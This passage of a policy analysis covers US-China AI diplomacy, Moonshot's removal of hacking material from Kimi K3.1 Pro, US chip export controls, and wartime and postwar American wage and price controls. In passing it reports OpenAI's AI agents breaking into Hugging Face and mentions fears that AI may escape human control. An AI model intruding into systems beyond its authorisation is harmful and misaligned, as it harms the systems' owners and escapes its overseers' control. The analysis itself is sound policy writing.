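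*China Daily*, another state newspaper, was just as suspicious of the American companies but called for the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* adds that China's standards and internet regulators have warned that AI may escape human control. So Chinese officials accept at least part of Amodei's argument about the danger, but none of them offered to slow down.

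Two weeks later the governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement limits AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

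The channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But just before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer a call, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even a perfect hotline would not let either country verify what the other was training. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

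The Shenzhen meeting did produce one agreed limit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It may have been easy to reach because keeping a person in charge of a missile launch does not give the other country's AI companies a head start.

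The clearest example of a Chinese developer restraining itself came from Moonshot in October. While building Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company found hacking material in its training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept general coding skills, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%.

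Moonshot chose a precaution suited to open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove a filter that makes it refuse dangerous requests, but teaching the model what it never learned takes more work. Moonshot had been less careful with its previous model, Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking, The Decoder reports.

Moonshot gave up little, however. Even with the precautions, the new model was better at hacking than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The state may also have influenced the decision. The Indian Express reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. These rules were only a draft, but Moonshot had good reason to consider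 them because it was about to publish its model's weights worldwide.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This ties its limit to the best models anyone has built, most of which are American. As American labs advance, Moonshot can release models that are better at hacking and stay within the limit. If American labs slowed down, the limit would rise more slowly too, but it covers only hacking ability and only Moonshot's open-weight models.

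## Chip export controls on Chinese developers

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and since November 2026 it has also restricted the chips they can rent abroad. Chinese developers never agreed to these limits, so they last only as long as the US government is willing to enforce them. It loosened the controls in 2025, partly in return for money, and began tightening them again in 2026.

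### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences that exporters need to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS refuses nearly all applications that it reviews under a "presumption of denial", but exporters that meet the conditions have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips need one too if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Otherwise a company could split a powerful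 chip into several small ones and sell them together.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. BIS dropped that condition and added the density test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below another threshold of 2,400. The H20 is weak for training, but its fast memory makes it good at running models.

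China could escape these limits by making its own advanced chips, so the controls also cover chipmaking equipment. The most important machines are lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes its advanced chips with scanners from the Dutch company ASML, and China makes no equivalent suitable for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The United States claims authority over many foreign machines because they contain American parts or rely on American technology. In December 2024, BIS extended these controls and blacklisted 140 more organisations, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

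### What loosened the rules

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, days before the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not issue a replacement for 18 months. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the resulting gap. An older rule barred exporters from sending chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

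It also became unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy chips outright. BIS did not confirm until May 2026 that these sales still needed licences. Nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries had bought by then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

Nvidia wanted to resume sales to its Chinese customers. In April 2025 the US government told the company to get licences for the H20, and in July the government said it would grant them. In return, Nvidia would hand over 15% of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, for a 25% share. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports both percentages. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the H200s travel from Taiwan to the United States for inspection before going on to China, and the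 government collects its 25% as an import duty when they enter the United States. The government probably chose this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the official terms. It applies case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users.

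Nvidia pays the government for exceptions to the export controls. If an H200 costs $30,000, every 100,000 licensed chips bring in $750 million. That gives the government a financial reason to loosen a rule that it justifies on grounds of national security.

The US allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China with restrictions, but Chinese officials told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

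China could also retaliate because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars and many weapons. By May 2025 it had responded to American controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the controls.

On 29 September 2025 BIS introduced the "Affiliates Rule", which extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Until then, a blacklisted company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. After six weeks, in a trade truce that November, BIS suspended the rule for a year and China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule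 Expansion* (2025). China therefore won relief from one means of enforcement, but the thresholds for chips stayed in place.

### The rules and bills of late 2026

BIS closed most of the rental gap in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s), according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already in use, and data centres serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well.

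The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese lab could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That might be enough to serve customers, but it would be a poor way to train one large model, because linking the sites would bring them under the rule. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use, so BIS has to rely on data centres to report what their customers are doing. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

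Congress may soon make the controls much harder to loosen. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Business Times reports that negotiators made few changes to the bills.

The version of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) introduced in April would reduce the president's freedom to approve chip sales to China. It would immediately end all existing licences for China and require BIS to refuse new applications until two weeks after the administration had given Congress a national AI strategy. After that, BIS would have to show Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it and certify that the sale would not erode the American lead in total computing power. According to The Business Times, the bill would also block, for at least 18 months,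 sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200.

The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced machines in Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still service them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give the administration 240 days to persuade allied governments to match American controls. If the allies didn't, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies, for example by restricting the American components in their machines. The United States could lift these controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding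 that the ally had weakened its rules.

That gives American toolmakers some assurance that foreign rivals will not take the business American companies have to refuse. ChinaTalk expects the act to make the controls almost impossible to change, but the House text expires after five years. The final bill is also softer on servicing than earlier drafts, since foreign companies could still maintain restricted machines with American permission.

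The Chip Security Act is meant to show where chips go after export. The bill's original text gave the U.S. Commerce Department 180 days to require chips to have "location verification", but the final bill allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November the company said it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to install its own tracking software.

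A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. Since then, Democrats have won control of the next Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become involved in a scandal over his alleged ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that both events have added momentum to the bills. A control that depends so much on one company's standing in Washington could lose support just as quickly, though repealing a statute is harder than changing a BIS rule.

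### How much compute gets through

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add another 1.3 million in 2027, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from a sample of the world's AI supercomputers, that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%.

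Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites the institute's October report, which found that chips rented abroad supply 24% of China's computing power. That is about 400,000 H100s' worth on the figures above. Renting would have supplied about half of the growth in 2027, so strict enforcement of the November rule could deprive China of up to 650,000 H100s' worth of new capacity. The historian Chris Miller says the rule would be "a pretty big shift" if the government makes even a half-hearted effort to enforce it.

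Licensed sales could matter even more. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. If all of them were H200s and reached their buyers, they would provide more than twice as much computing power as China rents. Many probably never arrived, given Beijing's reluctance and Nvidia's decision to stop H200 sales. But the approvals show that six months of licensing can allow China more computing power than closing a large loophole would take away.

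Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told the Senate he believed it was happening.

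A fine may not be enough to stop a profitable trade. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, shipped $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company by way of South Korea, and agreed in February to pay $252 million, as BIS reports in *News and Updates* (2026). That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. A company that makes a 50% profit on such sales still comes out ahead, on average, if BIS catches fewer than a quarter of them. (Prison and the loss of export privileges raise the cost, and those responsible at Applied Materials no longer work there.)

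Chinese developers' other source of computing power is China's own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That is an opinion piece by a former congressman, and it gives no source for the figures. Huawei's chips are still weaker than Nvidia's best, so these figures can't be added directly to a count of H100s.

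Chinese labs can partly get around the export controls, but the controls still constrain them. The labs would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers if they could get enough good chips at home. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also reports that several Chinese labs now take a year or more between releases, up from six months.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, and never less than four. The AI Futures Project gives a similar range of four to eight months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December. Alibaba says its Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has not released, rivals the models of Anthropic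 and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall in November. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American labs have not released, so the full gap may be larger.

China has roughly a fifth of America's computing power, so it might be expected to trail by more than it does. One explanation is distillation, which chip controls don't prevent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, the controls may be holding Chinese labs back more than the gap suggests.

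DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, which critics often cite as proof that the controls had failed, is weak evidence about the stricter rules that BIS introduced in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until that revision. The model therefore showed how much a skilled team could do with chips that the first controls allowed.

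### A lead now or a rival later

Opponents argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A former congressman, writing in Townhall, compares them to a 1998 law, which he voted for, that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He thinks Huawei's growth shows the same thing happening with chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2025 that China's chipmakers were "nanoseconds behind us", though he had an interest in being allowed to sell there.

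The comparison with satellites is useful but not very close, because foreign companies could build satellites without American parts. Chinese chipmakers still depend on ASML's scanners, and the United States and its allies control exports of those too. Huawei's shipments were growing quickly while foreign engineers were still servicing the machines in Chinese factories, so the MATCH Act could slow that growth. Demand for AI chips has also boomed everywhere, so Huawei's sales would have grown even if Nvidia had stayed in the market.

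The usefulness of chip controls depends as much on how soon the lead is needed as on how fast China can replace American chips. Suppose Chinese factories now make the equivalent of 500,000 H100s a year. Without controls, China imports another 2 million a year and its own output grows by 30% annually. With controls, it imports none, but its output grows by 90% annually, close to Huawei's recent rate. In the first year, the controls cut China's supply from 2.65 million to 0.95 million. By the third year, China gets 3.4 million chips with the controls and 3.1 million without them. If restrictions on equipment hold Chinese output growth to 50%, the controls reduce China's supply until the sixth year.

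These numbers are made up, apart from Huawei's growth rate, but they illustrate why people who accept the same evidence can disagree. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within two or three years, or who wants American labs to use their lead to slow down, has reason to accept faster substitution later. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades has much more reason to worry about that substitution.

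Beijing's response to the H200 makes it doubtful that renewed American chip sales would reverse China's shift to domestic chips. American officials approved H200 sales to China partly because they hoped to slow its push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese regulators instead considered making companies buy domestic chips to qualify for imported ones. The controls may well have persuaded Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, as the critics say, but four years later it seems determined to replace them whether or not Washington eases the controls.

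The Cairo Review's essay objects instead that the controls have prevented the United States and China from working together on AI safety. The controls have not prevented all cooperation, since the two governments still agreed on their channel for AI incidents. The truce over rare earths shows that Washington will trade away part of the controls for something it needs, but it has not offered to do so in return for a Chinese limit on AI development.

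## American wage controls in the Second World War and the Korean War

American unions agreed to a limit on themselves, unlike the Chinese developers under chip controls. In December 1941 they promised not to strike for the rest of the war, and the government then held down their basic wage rates more firmly than prices. The arrangement lasted until Japan surrendered in August 1945, then collapsed within months. In the Korean War, the unions' representatives walked off the wage board about three weeks after the government froze wages. A year later the steel companies refused to accept a wage award unless they could raise prices.

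### From recommendations to binding decisions

In March 1941 the United States was at peace but arming quickly, and strikes were interrupting military production. President Roosevelt set up a National Defense Mediation Board of union, employer and public members, which could recommend a settlement but not impose one. The parties accepted its recommendations in 37 of 41 cases, according to *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization* (Chalmers and Derber, 1950), a study by former officials of the wartime boards. In November the board refused to recommend a union shop, which would have required every worker to join the union, at coal mines owned by steel companies. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the country's two union federations, withdrew its members from the board, which largely stopped functioning.

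After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, union and employer leaders promised Roosevelt that there would be no strikes or lockouts and agreed to accept the decisions of a new board. The National War Labor Board began work in January 1942, with twelve members divided equally among unions, employers and the public. The leaders had not settled the two hardest questions, wages and compulsory union membership, so the Board had to work out rules for both case by case.

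### The Little Steel formula

In April 1942 Roosevelt announced a seven-point programme against inflation that included price ceilings, higher taxes and stable wages. The steelworkers' union accepted stable wages without insisting that the other six points come first. In return, it had the president's public assurance that he would use all his executive power to carry out the programme, according to the National War Labor Board's *Report to the President on the Wartime Relationship of Wages* (1945).

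The Board set its wage ceiling that July, in a case about the "Little Steel" companies, the smaller rivals of U.S. Steel. It found that living costs had risen about 15% between January 1941 and May 1942. It therefore allowed each group of workers a raise of 15% of their average hourly pay in January 1941, excluding overtime, minus any general raises since then. Workers who had averaged 80 cents an hour and had since received 7 cents could get another 5 cents. Those who had already received 12 cents could get nothing more for the cost of living, however much prices rose later.

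At first the Board could rule only on disputes, so the ceiling did not stop an employer who wanted to pay more. By the summer of 1942 many employers were short of workers. But a raise at one plant attracts workers only until other plants match it, and then they all pay more for the same workforce. In October Congress passed the Stabilization Act, which prohibited most wage increases without the Board's permission. Employers could then decline to raise wages with less fear of losing workers to competitors.

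Farmers got better terms than workers. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 forbade ceilings on farm products below 110% of "parity", the price that would give farmers the purchasing power they had before the First World War. Many food prices could therefore keep rising. The October act tightened this rule, but farmers' allies in Congress kept pressing for more. In 1943 Roosevelt vetoed two bills that threatened to raise farm prices, and in April he ordered officials to "hold the line" on wages and prices. The same order took away the Board's power to change the Little Steel formula, which left workers with a fixed ceiling. Restraint on farm prices still depended partly on the president's willingness to veto bills.

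### How far pay fell behind prices

The Board's figures for manufacturing workers show why unions and officials could disagree about whether the ceiling was fair. The cost-of-living figures include an allowance for price increases that the official index missed.

| Increase in | January 1941 to October 1942 | October 1942 to October 1944 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 20.5% | 7.5% | 29.5% |
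| Basic wage rates | 15.0% | 3.2% | 19.7% |
| Hourly earnings without overtime, adjusted for moves between industries | 21.5% | 12.5% | 36.7% |
| Weekly earnings | 46.0% | 20.8% | 76.3% |

By October 1944, basic wage rates bought about 8% less than in January 1941, but weekly earnings bought 36% more because people were working longer hours at overtime rates and moving into better-paid jobs. The public members of the National War Labor Board concluded in February 1945 that there was no general injustice to correct. Unions thought the official index greatly understated the rise in prices, and they worried about what would happen when the overtime stopped and only the basic rate remained. The Board called the concern about overtime legitimate and conceded that living costs had risen fastest for the lowest-paid workers, who spent more of their money on food and clothing.

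The controls coincided with much lower inflation. The figures in Chalmers and Derber's study imply that consumer prices rose by about 10% a year between January 1941 and October 1942, and by 3% a year from then until August 1945. These figures don't isolate the effect of the wage ceiling, because price controls and rationing tightened too.

### What the unions got in return

Unions wanted either the union shop or the closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members. The Board would not impose either on an unwilling employer that did not already have one. Under its compromise, called "maintenance of membership", nobody had to join a union, but members had to stay in it until the contract expired or risk dismissal. From June 1942 the Board usually gave members 15 days to leave the union before the rule took effect.

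The National War Labor Board (1943) justified this partly as compensation. A union that could not strike or win general raises might lose members, and in peacetime it might have won a union shop by striking. The employers' representatives objected that the government should not make a company dismiss a competent worker for leaving a union. They also argued that if unions received everything they might have won by striking, they had given up nothing. That argument was stronger for the unions than for their members, because the unions gained security while the members' basic wages stayed under the ceiling.

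The rule also helped union leaders enforce the no-strike pledge. If a union expelled a member for leading an unauthorised strike, the employer might have to dismiss that person. Brecher writes in *The World War II and post-war strike wave* that unions enforced the pledge in exchange for rights that helped them grow and made their leaders less vulnerable to pressure from members. The Board could also withhold these rights. Brecher reports that in September 1942 it refused union security to a union at General Electric in Buffalo because of a few hours' strike that June.

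National union membership rose from about 9 million to 15 million during the war, and the CIO roughly doubled in size, according to Lichtenstein's *Defending the No-Strike Pledge*. Maintenance of membership cannot explain all of this growth, because it kept members in without requiring anyone to join. War factories were also hiring millions of people, often in industries that the unions had recently organised. The government also used war contracts to put pressure on employers. Ford and the Little Steel companies accepted unions only after learning that they would otherwise get none, according to Lawyers, Guns and Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2026).

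### The coal strikes and the ways round the ceiling

The coal miners challenged the wage ceiling in 1943. Their leader, John L. Lewis, demanded another $2 a day, and about half a million miners stopped work several times that year. Roosevelt seized the mines. In June Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over his veto. The act gave the president explicit power to seize struck plants and made it a crime to encourage a strike in a plant under government control.

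The miners eventually got about $1.50 more a day. Most of it paid for travel underground and a shorter lunch break, so the Board could approve the deal without formally raising the ceiling. The country lost 13.5 million working days to strikes and lockouts in 1943, more than three times the 1942 total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages Caused by Labor-Management Disputes in 1945* (1946). That was still only 0.15% of available working time, and the number fell by about a third in 1944.

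Other unions obtained smaller concessions on fringe benefits, such as holiday pay and extra pay for night shifts. Time's *Labor* reported that in late 1944 the Board acknowledged that living costs had risen by 29–30% but refused to abandon the 15% formula for the steelworkers, giving them better vacations and more pay for night work instead. Employers could also raise pay through promotions and merit increases, and those short of workers had good reason to do so. Building workers had a separate wage board that sometimes allowed rates to rise by more than 60%, according to Time.

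Chalmers and Derber think the government could keep its ceiling on wage rates because it was flexible about fringe benefits. The ceiling's survival is therefore less impressive than it looks. A rule without exceptions would probably have caused more strikes, but the exceptions rewarded unions and employers for relabeling raises as benefits.

### What the war and the government added

Over the whole war, work stoppages took up 0.11% of working time. Patriotism was an important reason the figure was so low, but Pizzolato, in *Strikes in the United States since World War II*, describes the no-strike pledge as a strategic decision too, because opponents could easily portray strikers as undermining the war effort. Striking therefore hurt a union politically even when no law punished it. Union leaders also feared that Congress would impose something harsher if the voluntary system failed.

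Shared purpose did not prevent every strike. There were 14,731 work stoppages between Pearl Harbor and Japan's surrender, and national unions authorised few, if any, of them. Union leaders had promised not to strike, but they could not always make local members keep that promise.

The government could do several things that competitors in a voluntary agreement usually cannot. It could seize a plant that defied the Board, whether the union or the employer was at fault, and it could refuse to count illegal wage increases as business expenses. It could also make employers grant maintenance of membership, and so reward unions for their restraint with a concession from employers. The White House Accord on AI does not give anyone comparable powers.

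The Board also gave unions some assurance, because their representatives took part in its decisions and could see whether other workers were getting larger raises. Unions had much less influence over prices, because their representatives at the Office of Price Administration were largely advisers. They could therefore help enforce the limit on their own members' wages more easily than the limit on prices they had asked for in return.

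### The strike wave after the war

Soon after Japan surrendered, President Truman allowed employers to raise wages without approval, provided they did not use the increase to justify higher prices. The war was no longer a reason for workers to put off demands for higher pay, and many were losing their overtime. A worker on a 48-hour week had earned 52 hours' pay because the last eight hours paid time and a half. Going back to 40 hours cut that worker's weekly pay by 23%. Some of the larger unions demanded raises big enough to make up the difference.

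Stoppages took up 0.17% of working time from January 1945 until the surrender and 1.07% for the rest of the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workers lost 8.6 million days in October alone, almost as many as in the whole of 1944. In November about 200,000 workers struck at General Motors, and they were still out at the end of the year.

The wage limits broke down in February 1946, when the government let steel companies raise prices by $5 a ton as part of a settlement that raised workers' pay by 18½ cents an hour. By June price control had effectively broken down too. Chalmers and Derber suggest that raising the Little Steel ceiling as living costs rose might have reduced the pressure for post-war raises. But they warn that doing so during the war might have led farmers and businesses to demand higher prices, and the government might then have loosened the whole programme.

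### The walkout of 1951

Truman froze wages and prices in January 1951, seven months after the Korean War began. The defence programme had taken only 7% of national product in December, and officials expected it to reach 18% by the end of 1951, according to Kaufmann's *The Problem of Coordinating*. The main union and business organisations both opposed direct controls.

A new Wage Stabilization Board, with three members each from unions, industry and the public, had to decide how far wages could rise above their January 1950 level. The union members wanted 12%, not counting fringe benefits. The others outvoted them and set the limit at 10%, and in February the unions began boycotting the Board, as Time's *Mobilization* reported. They soon left the other mobilisation agencies as well.

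The unions boycotted the whole programme because they wanted a share in deciding how strictly the government would limit everyone else, not just because of two percentage points. OPEIU (1951), an office workers' union newspaper, said they were protesting against the "botched job" that the agencies were doing for consumers. The unions also objected to the power of Charles E. Wilson, the former head of General Electric, who ran the mobilisation. Wilson claimed not to understand their demands, and according to Time he told reporters, "I'm damned if I know what they want".

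The unions returned that spring after Truman gave them seats on a new advisory board for mobilisation policy and enlarged the wage board, which could now recommend settlements for other kinds of dispute in defence industries. The government also let cost-of-living clauses in existing contracts operate until the end of June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Labor Month in Review* (1951). Industry groups disliked the wage board's wider powers, but their representatives took their seats. The unions still wanted tougher price controls and, OPEIU reported, complained that "the cards are still stacked against the consumer public".

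The right to leave a wage board worked like an unwritten release clause. Chalmers and Derber describe it as a real veto in the Second World War, though one that either side could use only at considerable sacrifice. In 1951, during the smaller Korean War, unions could leave and come back with more influence. Union representatives walked out of another wage board, the Pay Board, in 1972.

### The steel companies' price

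The steelworkers' contract expired at the end of 1951, and the companies offered no improvement. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union kept working while it waited. In March 1952 the Board recommended raises averaging 13¼ cents an hour that year, another 2½ cents the following January, and a modified union shop. The union had wanted more but accepted these terms, and the companies rejected them.

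The government handled wages and prices separately. One board considered the raise, and the companies could then apply to the Office of Price Stabilization for a price increase. According to *Steel Seizure Case*, that office would normally approve an increase only if an industry's profits fell to 85% of their level in its best three years between 1946 and 1949. Steel profits were well above that level, so the companies had little reason to settle wages first and hope for a price increase afterwards.

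In a broadcast reproduced by the Truman Library (1952), Truman said the companies were earning $19.50 a ton and the Board's terms would cost them $4 or $5. He accused them of demanding a $12 price increase, which would leave them with a profit of $26 or $27 a ton. In an advertisement, *A Report to the American Public*, the companies denied ever asking for $12. They said the union's demands would raise their costs by more than $1 billion a year, whereas Truman's figures imply roughly $500 million to $650 million. But even a $1 billion increase would have left them with nearly $12 a ton, slightly more than they averaged in the three years before the war. (These profits are before tax, and taxes had risen.)

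Wilson thought the wage award was too generous. He believed that Truman had agreed to a smaller raise and a price increase of $4 or $5 a ton, according to EBSCO, and he resigned when Truman did not support that compromise.

On 8 April, hours before a strike was due to start, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the mills. He could instead have sought a court order delaying the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Truman said that the union had already waited 99 days, and that the mills would shut down for a week or two before a court could act.

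The companies sued. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress, even though the Korean War gave him a strong argument for keeping them open. Congress had given Roosevelt explicit authority in 1943, but that authority had expired, and Congress had chosen not to include a similar power in the Taft-Hartley Act.

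About 560,000 workers then went on strike, and the dispute lasted until 24 July. The union won terms close to those it had sought in the spring. Because the steel companies had held out, the government let them charge about $5.20 more a ton, which was more than the price rules entitled them to. Truman had said in April that the paper, brass, truck and car-parts industries had all been refused price increases, accepted the decision and gone on producing.

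## American wage and price restraint from 1962 to 1979

The government ended the steel strike of 1952 by letting the companies raise prices along with wages. Three later presidents tried to hold down both. Kennedy relied on persuasion and pressure in 1962, Nixon imposed legal controls between 1971 and 1974, and in 1978 Carter asked Congress to compensate workers who accepted small raises if prices rose faster than their pay.

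### The steel price increase of April 1962

In January 1962 Kennedy's economic advisers published "guideposts" for wages and prices. If wages in every industry rose only as fast as productivity in the whole economy, labour costs per unit of output would stay about the same, and most companies would have no reason to raise prices. Kennedy had already asked the heads of twelve steel companies for stable prices in his September 1961 *Letter to Leaders of the Steel Industry on the Need for Price Stability*, but none of them promised anything.

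President Kennedy put intense pressure on the steelworkers' union to limit its demands, according to *U.S. Steel Announces Price Increases, Angering President Kennedy*, a page on Realtime 1960s, a website that retells the decade's news day by day. At the end of March the union agreed to a contract with no general wage increase in the first year and about 10 cents an hour, or 2.5%, in pensions and other benefits. On 10 April U.S. Steel, the largest producer, raised its prices by an average of $6 a ton, about 3.5%.

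The union had expected stable prices in return for its restraint, but it had signed first and had no release clause. Kennedy, who had encouraged that expectation, accused the companies of "irresponsible defiance" of the public interest (Realtime 1960s' *President Kennedy Assails Steel Corporations at News Conference*). Seven other large producers followed U.S. Steel in raising prices. Inland, Kaiser, Armco and a few smaller companies had not yet done so, and the administration concentrated on them. An under-secretary of commerce telephoned a friend who was Inland's vice-chairman. The government also opened grand jury proceedings that might have led to an antitrust case, and it threatened to buy its steel from companies that had not raised prices (Realtime 1960s). The Defense Department gave Lukens, one of those companies, an order for submarine plate worth about $5 million.

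On 13 April Inland and Kaiser announced that they would keep their old prices. Bethlehem, the second-largest producer, cancelled its increase, and U.S. Steel cancelled its own late that afternoon, 72 hours after announcing it. By early evening seven of the eight companies had withdrawn their increases, according to Realtime 1960s' *Steel Industry Backs Down on Price Increase, Kennedy Triumphant*. The eighth, Wheeling, followed the next morning.

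The holdouts had only about a seventh of the industry's capacity, but they mattered because they had room to produce more. Kennedy said that month that steel companies were using 60% or 70% of their capacity and would earn more by reaching 90% than by raising prices (Realtime 1960s' *President Affirms His Support for American Business*).

Suppose every company runs at 65% of capacity and could run at 90%, and each $100 of steel leaves $30 after the costs that vary with output. A 3.5% price increase raises the $30 to $33.50, so it is profitable for a company that loses less than 10.4% of its tonnage. Holdouts that kept the old price, with 14% of the industry's capacity, could take about 6% of the other companies' sales, too little to make the increase unprofitable. If Bethlehem, with roughly 15% of capacity, returns to the old price, it and the holdouts could take nearly 16% of the remaining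 companies' sales, enough to make the increase unprofitable for those companies.

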